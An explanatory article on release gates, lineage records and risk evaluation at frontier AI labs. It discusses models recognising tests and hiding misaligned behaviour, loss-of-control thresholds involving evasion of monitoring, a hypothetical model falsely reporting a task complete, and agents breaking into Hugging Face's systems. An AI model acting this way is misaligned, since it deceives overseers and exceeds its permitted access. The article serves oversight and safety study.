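# Release gates and model lineage records as safety controls at frontier AI companies

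## What release gates and lineage records are

A release gate is a review that an AI model must pass before it moves to a wider stage of use, such as from a research team to a company's whole staff, or from the staff to the public. A lineage record is a written or machine-readable account of the earlier models, data, training steps and later changes that produced a particular version of a model. Frontier companies, meaning those that build the most capable models, use gates to decide whether a model is safe enough to go further. With a lineage record, they can establish which version they made that decision about. This matters because a frontier model goes through many versions, and engineers often keep changing it after the review.

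### How a frontier model is made

A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each weight sets the strength of one connection between two of the model's processing nodes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so developers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

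Pretraining is the first large training run, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training is the training that comes afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of another. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Post-training is also the easiest stage to repeat. A few more days of it cost little compared with pretraining and may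 still change what the model does.

During training, the software saves checkpoints, each a copy of the model's weights at one moment. A team may return to an earlier checkpoint, or train one checkpoint separately for two products. The resulting versions branch like a family tree, and only a few reach users.

A released product also includes more than a checkpoint. The developer adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Classifiers, usually smaller models, screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Tools let the model search the web or run code. Safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model, include training it to refuse harmful requests, which changes the weights, and classifiers, monitoring and limits on who gets access, which do not. An engineer can therefore change a product's risk without changing the weights,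 for example by switching off a classifier. An engineer can also replace the weights without changing the product's name.

### The parts of a release gate

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers three stages of a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and automated agents. External deployment means making the model available to anyone outside the company, whether selected partners or the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model advances from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. There are thus two gates. The first matters because a model in staff use at OpenAI can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

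It helps to take a gate apart into trigger, evidence, decision maker, possible outcomes and record.

The trigger is the event that makes the review compulsory. It is usually a plan to widen the model's use, but it can also be a sign that the model has reached a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. An example would be the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set such thresholds.

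Reviewers look at evidence from tests of the model and its safeguards. A safety case demands more: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors will be hard. The public usually sees a selection of the evidence in a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

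Someone must then decide whether to release the model, and the process is a gate only if they have the authority to refuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a deployment needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

A release gate can end in approval, approval with conditions, a return for more safeguards, or refusal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets its legal duties, rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The decision matters more when it is harder to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published for download.

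The last step is to record the decision. OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers the risks acceptable, along with the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The approval therefore rests on certain assumptions, and a later reader can check whether they are still true.

### The questions a lineage record should settle

Someone who holds the lineage record for a model version should be able to find out:

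- which checkpoint this version came from, and which checkpoint that one came from, back to the first training run;
- what training or other change separates each version from its parent, with what data, and when;
- which tests the developer ran on exactly this version, and which on a relative;
- where this version is now running.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines the parent-child relation. A model *f* is a provenance model of *g* if *g* is obtained from *f* "through lighter customizations", which include fine-tuning, changes of architecture and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run). A developer's own record should also cover the training data and any other model whose outputs were used in training.

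Two tools from software security tie such a record to actual files. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a particular step on a particular file. Matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. Different hashes are much less informative, because three weeks of new training will change the hash, but so will quantisation or a change of file format. A reviewer needs the file's history as well as its hash to know which of these happened.

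### Checkpoint A and checkpoint B

In a hypothetical case, a company's safety team spends two weeks testing checkpoint A for dangerous capabilities, writes a report and gets approval for release. An engineer then notices that A sometimes stops halfway through a long programming task and outputs a message that the task is complete. The post-training team gives A three more days of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, confirms that the fault is gone, and saves the result as checkpoint B. The company releases B on schedule under the product name in the safety report, although that report describes tests of A.

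| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on | March 1 | March 18 |
| Parent | an earlier post-training checkpoint | checkpoint A |
| Last training step | general post-training | three days of reinforcement learning on programming |
| Hash begins | 7c1e | e904 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | March 2 to 14 | none |
| Approval | March 15 | none of its own |
| In customers' hands | no | from March 20 |

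Every sentence in the report is true of checkpoint A, and nobody in this story lied or tried to get round the rules. But the company does not know whether B is as safe as A. It may well be, since three days of training on programming could have left everything else much the same. The training could also have made the model better at finding security holes, which draws on similar skills, or less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

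A company with only the gate has a proper approval, but the approval is attached to a product name that covers both checkpoints. If the company has only the lineage record, it has accurately recorded that B is A plus three days of training, but no one is responsible for reading that entry or able to delay the launch because of it.

A reviewer would first need to notice that the file on the servers has a different hash from the file the testers used. The reviewer should then check when and why the file changed. Here, training took place after the tests ended, so this is more than a change of format. The content of the training also matters, because programming practice is relevant to the risk of cyberattack, while practice at writing in Welsh probably isn't. The reviewer should also find out which of A's tests anyone repeated on B (here, only the check for the original fault) and whether B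 runs behind the same classifiers and system prompt as A did in testing. Finally, the written approval may list conditions under which it lapses, and new training may be one of them.

OpenAI's published rules address cases of this sort. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its formal report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, and its first example is a material change in capabilities through further post-training. It also says that it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Both provisions depend on someone knowing that the training happened. It also takes tests to find out whether three days of training materially changed the capabilities, but people order tests when they already suspect a change. A lineage record can solve this problem because the record of a new training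 step can itself trigger the review, before anyone has formed a view of the step's effects.

### What makes these controls institutional

Release gates and lineage records are institutional controls, which work through duties, approvals and records rather than through the model's training. A gate limits what people may do with a model, and it applies even if refusal training, which changes what the model tends to do, has failed in a way nobody yet understands.

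An institutional control inherits the weaknesses of the institution that runs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that the pace of development creates pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. The company with checkpoint B faced this pressure because it had a launch date. A gate also depends on the tests behind it, and the same report warns that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world risk.

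### Where the two controls came from

Lineage records grew out of efforts to document machine learning better. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a sheet like those for electronic components, which set out operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Later that year, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page card for every released model. Their main concern was bias, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women, so most of the card deals with how performance varies between groups. But one field is for the model version and "how does it differ from previous versions", partly so that users can connect known bugs to the right version, the problem raised by checkpoints A and B.

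Other researchers were working on provenance, the recorded history of data and the steps that transformed it. The survey *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) describes tools that represent this history as a graph and build on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

Model cards became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations each for the model card and datasheet papers, and notes that model cards are used on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. They worked less well for tracing which models were built from others. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) looked for medical models that had used PLIP, a model for medical images. PLIP had been trained partly on images from a collection in which investigators later found child sexual abuse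 material. The team had to search papers, cards and technical reports by hand, and found at least four such models after more than 60 hours of work.

Software developers had met this problem before. Package managers such as npm, which fetch the ready-made components a program needs, keep a machine-readable list of what depends on what, so a developer can check a whole project for components with known flaws. Wang and colleagues proposed the same kind of list for models and published more than 50 records in that format. More recently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet, a requirement that would act as a small gate.

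Release gates have a separate and shorter history. METR introduced the idea of a company policy for severe AI risks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed within months with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which committed it to setting up the Safety Advisory Group. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on May 21, 2024, spread the practice. The government announced that sixteen companies had signed and that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Four more companies signed later.

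Signatories followed through unevenly. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. Nine included conditions for halting a deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Gates have also moved earlier in a model's life. California's law on frontier AI covers decisions to use a model extensively inside the company as well as to deploy it, and OpenAI now argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

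METR compares the twelve policies on nine elements, which include capability thresholds, the security of model weights, and how a company revises its policy, but not lineage records.

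## How test results become a finding about risk

Nobody can directly measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so companies test something related and infer the answer from the result. For example, a company cannot ask a novice to make a biological weapon to find out whether its model could help. The inference has several steps, and an error in any of them can make the finding wrong.

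### From a threat model to a finding

A finding about risk starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, how they might do it, and what currently hinders them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

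A biology threat model might describe someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen. Much of the literature is public, but this person gets stuck when an experiment fails because they have no expert to ask. A model becomes dangerous in this scenario when it can do the expert's job, and the capability threshold describes that ability. OpenAI sorts such thresholds into three tiers.

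| | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Help on a par with public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Finishes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test |
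| Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

The finding depends on how a company defines words like "meaningful" and "substantial". OpenAI defines one of them by comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because each new model may add only a little to the one before, so a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find that one had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release can address better than testing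 before release. It also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

The next step is to choose proxy tests, which measure something close to the dangerous ability. For the biology threshold, these could be questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore work on elicitation by trying different prompts, giving the model more computing time, and building scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and lets the model work in many steps. OpenAI treats the result of a single round as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes an exception for a model's ability to speed up AI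 research. Outsiders might try harder than Google to get weapons advice out of a model, but Google doesn't expect them to put much more effort than it does into AI research. To assess that ability, Google can also look at how much its own work has sped up.

Experts then check the automated test results. OpenAI uses red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It also uses consultations and sometimes expensive third-party evaluations.

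Developers also need a safety margin, since the model may be more capable than the tests showed and may improve before anyone tests it again. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for this purpose. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer but dropped the fixed number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be.

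Finally, someone weighs the evidence and makes a finding about risk. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment" that considers how sound the tests were. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, so two careful teams could reach different findings from the same scores.

### Ruling a threshold out

OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. These tests measure an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous task. For example, a model that cannot explain why a routine cell culture died is unlikely to coach a novice through a much harder project, but a correct explanation doesn't rule out poor advice at every later stage.

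Failing a test rules out an ability only if the testers brought out everything the model could do, and OpenAI's rule of treating test results as a lower bound on ability assumes that they may not have. Poor performance on fairly easy tests after a serious effort at elicitation would be convincing evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a near miss on a hard test is much weaker evidence.

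If passing a test proves little and failing proves something only when the gap is wide, the results for many models will be inconclusive. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards, which is sensible when a false alarm leads to some unnecessary classifiers and access limits, and a miss could lead to deaths. But OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a promise to do it every time. The approach also becomes less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes every proxy test, the tests no longer distinguish between models, and the company needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as trials with human participants.

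### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and the company still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: help for people with basic technical training, and the ability to replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. The other two concern automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

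The misalignment threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. Anthropic applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model could therefore cross the threshold without new training if the company gave it more access.

Anthropic has also moved away from fixed tests. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, reasoning that tests written in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early. The February 2026 rewrite built its recommendations for the whole industry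 around "strong arguments" for safety. An argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when an argument has failed. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on April 17, 2026, has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and adds lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe harm. It defines its misuse levels by their consequences. For example, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattack when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply that definition, Google DeepMind must estimate what the model can do, how many people would try such attacks, and how much damage they would do. One tracked level is defined cautiously. A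 model reaches it when its stealth and situational awareness mean that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it is "still distant" and the risk remains acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold as part of its response. That is reasonable when the original test proved too easy, but it also means that a company can change a threshold after its own model has reached it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

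The companies also measure added danger against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for its novice threshold is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. The same test result could support different findings at different companies. Google DeepMind also considers rival models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it may release a model that has reached a critical level, partly because a competitor's model is just as capable and less well guarded.

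### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a finding can be only loosely tied to any particular model. The threshold is met if either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would have had without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it saw before such contributions. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

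Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so Anthropic would need to see something like that in one year for the threshold to be met. Since July, the policy has also excluded the case where AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles slow it down by as much, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged.

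Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers from its models, covered this threshold, and METR reviewed that part with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the same day, AP (2026) reported an independent group's analysis that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's test uses a slightly different baseline, the rate of progress before AI contributed much.

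Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing describes where the company's research is heading.

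A release gate needs a finding about a specific model, but here the finding is about the company. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a model that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no single model has, it is unclear from the wording whether the review is required. The burden of proof also differs. Anthropic's threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, whereas under the rule OpenAI describes, METR's early November judgment of "plausible" might have been enough.

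Outsiders will struggle to settle such questions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

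Capability tests measure what a model can do, and a single success can be enough to show that it has a capability. Other tests measure a model's tendencies, such as how often it lies about its work or helps with a request it should refuse. Testers usually hope to see none of this behavior, and it is easy to read too much into a test that finds none.

Suppose a model misbehaves at random in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians conventionally look for the *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

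(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If people then use the model a million times, the result is compatible with up to about 1,000 harmful events. The true number may be zero, since the calculation gives only an upper bound. Lowering that bound to ten events in a million uses would require 300,000 clean tests.

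Real tests usually support a weaker claim than the formula gives. The formula assumes independent tests, but a team may produce 3,000 prompts by varying the details in 30 scenarios. If the model treats all the variants of a scenario alike, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The grader can also miss bad answers. If it catches only half of them, the ceiling for 3,000 independent tests doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, or 2,000 events in a million uses.

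The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Testers write prompts about dangers they have thought of, and these can leave out the long, messy conversations, odd documents and unexpected combinations of tools that users bring. Some users deliberately search for the rare prompt that gets round a safeguard, and a low average failure rate does not protect against someone who needs only one failure and can keep trying.

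### When models recognise a test

None of the arithmetic helps if the model behaves differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI, in work with the evaluation company Apollo Research, states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

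UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, improved the software environment in which it runs its tests to remove clues that a model was being tested. Afterwards, models could not reliably tell real deployment data from ordinary deployment tasks run in that environment. When asked, they could still pick out the alignment tests, because a scenario that offers a model the chance to sabotage safety research looks unusual however realistic the files around it are. In later work that covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI again found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from deployment data when prompted. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted sabotage, which is encouraging, but the result would be more reassuring if the models had been unable to recognize the tests.

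A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act on it. An experiment from an Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, comes closer to testing whether a model does the latter. Researchers inhibited an internal representation that separates testing from ordinary conversation. The model then talked less about being tested, and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above that of two earlier Claude models and below that of a third. Suppressing other such representations, or random ones as a control, had much smaller effects. The model's awareness of being tested was therefore hiding some misaligned behaviour, though in this case not a dramatic amount. The method requires access to the model's internals, which many outside testers do not have.

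### Simulating deployment

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that addresses both unrealistic prompts and models' ability to recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts from real conversations with a model already in use, with identifying details removed. The researchers keep the beginning of each conversation, which may include several turns. Then the candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply. Graders can look for bad behaviour in these replies before any user sees them.

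Because the conversations are a representative sample of recent use, the simulated ones should resemble the traffic the candidate will receive. The paper argues that this largely reduces the problem of coverage to simulating enough conversations and spotting the bad replies. The 3/*n* rule applies far better here than to invented prompts. If a million replies were all clean and graded without error, the upper bound on the rate of bad replies would be about three in a million for traffic like that in the sample.

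OpenAI acknowledges that simulation only shows risks that occur above a certain frequency in current traffic, whereas traditional tests can target a behaviour that is extremely rare in deployment. In OpenAI's comparison, realistic context "seems to significantly mitigate" the model's recognition that it is being tested. Simulation also takes less effort for each new model once the infrastructure exists, because the company can reuse the conversations and graders.

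The method's design leaves other gaps. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the candidate might have taken the conversation in a different direction. Resampling a single reply also cannot show what the candidate would do over a hundred further steps of a task. People use a more capable model for new tasks, including ones its predecessor was too weak to attempt, and these are poorly represented in old traffic. The method therefore suits an update to an existing chatbot better than the first model able to run a laboratory or a long cyberattack.

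### What an alignment assessment can establish

Companies combine such methods into an alignment assessment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment. Showing that a model has no hidden bad tendencies is the hardest task for any of these methods.

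In its April alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, quotes this conclusion and disputes the reasoning behind it. As Redwood describes it, Anthropic argues that if the model were coherently misaligned, the assessment would probably have detected it. The argument therefore depends on how reliable the assessment is.

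How much a clean result should lower the estimated risk depends on how often the assessment catches misaligned models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 5% chance of being misaligned before the assessment, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result cuts that chance to about 0.3% if the assessment catches 95% of misaligned models, but only to about 2.6% if it catches half, in which case the company has learned rather little. The detection rate is lower if the model recognises tests, and nobody can measure it directly without models known to be misaligned in the relevant way.

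Redwood, which does not conclude that Mythos Preview was dangerous, argues that current assessments aren't critical, because models of this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone looks at the results. On that view, the reassurance about today's model comes more from the low starting estimate, whether 5% or some other figure, than from the assessment. That is worrying for later models, for which the starting estimate could be much higher.

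Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic clarified that certain passages concerned only risks from failures like those already identified in Mythos Preview, and that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. By August it was making a broader case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, these models' particular training, and the alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

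Four grounds support a finding better than one if each can fail without the others failing. These four may not be fully independent, because some of the experience with earlier models presumably came from similar tests. The argument from training is the most independent, but it holds only if the company knows exactly what training the model had, so a lineage record is itself safety evidence for that argument.

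Outside checks on this reasoning have so far been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

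### How long outside testers get

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. The team spent two weeks on checkpoint A, half that time.

Company policies are vaguer about how much time outsiders get with a model before release. Google DeepMind may involve external parties "where appropriate", and OpenAI counts third-party evaluations among the extra evidence it can draw on. The clearest deadline in Anthropic's policy gives external reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. Those reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new model, so the reviewers are often judging models that are already in use. METR's November review of the research threshold assessed models as of July 15, sixteen weeks before the review appeared.

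More time helps only if the testers have the right model. UK AISI reported results for "Opus 4.5 Preview", while the released product is Opus 4.5. Readers cannot tell from the name alone whether the two had the same weights or, if they did not, how much training separated them. Developers have a reason to hand over an early version, since post-training often continues until shortly before launch and a long outside test of the final weights would delay the release. If the company in the earlier example had given outsiders 20 business days with checkpoint B from the day it was saved, the launch would have moved from March 20 to the middle of April.

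## How a company decides to release, and who can refuse

A company that delays a launch for a month so that outsiders can test the final weights loses money and perhaps its lead, and the testers do not decide whether to delay. At the leading AI companies, the staff who measure a model's risks report their findings to executives, who also have to consider customers, rivals and investors.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

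Before a release decision, OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on the protections and the evidence that they work. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group then reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the model, test it further or strengthen the protections. Leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

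The advisory group is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, so its members presumably report to the executives they advise. Those executives can reject the group's advice. Removing that power is the first recommendation to OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The change would formally strengthen the gate, but it would also give executives more reason to care who sits on the group, and they could weaken the gate through appointments.

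Directors are outside management, so the board committee is a more independent check. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring on terms that also let the committee halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. But directors do not run the tests, so they depend on staff and executives to tell them when there is a reason to delay or halt a release.

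### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive responsible for its safety policy. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before deployment, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need either body's consent. The board could still have stopped a launch, because directors can overrule or replace a chief executive. The trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the company's directors. Its only option would have been to change the board, which would have been too slow to stop a launch.

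*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on whether their published policies provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and the median score was zero.

Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave several internal councils as examples. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

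| | OpenAI | Anthropic (October 2024 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | Staff write two reports and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff draw up a response plan |
| Who approves | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| Who oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear |
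| Who outside management can block a release | The board committee | The board, through its general powers | Unclear |

These are all people inside the company or on its board. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Governments can sometimes stop a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used an export-control order in June 2026 to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

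### Twenty-seven days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI documented its release decision for GPT-6 Astra unusually well. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments.

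The framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the higher Critical level, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also told the US government that the release would be late. A White House official described this as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

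The next announcement came on August 18, when OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed a July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of smaller jobs involving Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

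OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm finding that Astra was at the Critical level, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on general release on September 3, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI acted on its suspicion 25 days before it had a firm finding. If it had waited for that finding, Astra would have spent most of August in the old, less secure research environment. But the public learned that the model was at the Critical level only two days before it could use the model. The system card with the detailed evidence came out on the day of release, so outsiders could examine the decision only after OpenAI had made it.

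The two-week pause covered some of Astra's own training, but the larger runs that OpenAI held back for longer were for future versions of Astra. The name "Astra" therefore refers to both the released model and successors still in training. A reader would need the lineage record for the released weights to find out whether they had gone through the stricter training environment.

### The evidence that the safeguards worked

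OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarizes the internal Safeguards Report, leaving out details that might help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the internal report, and leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

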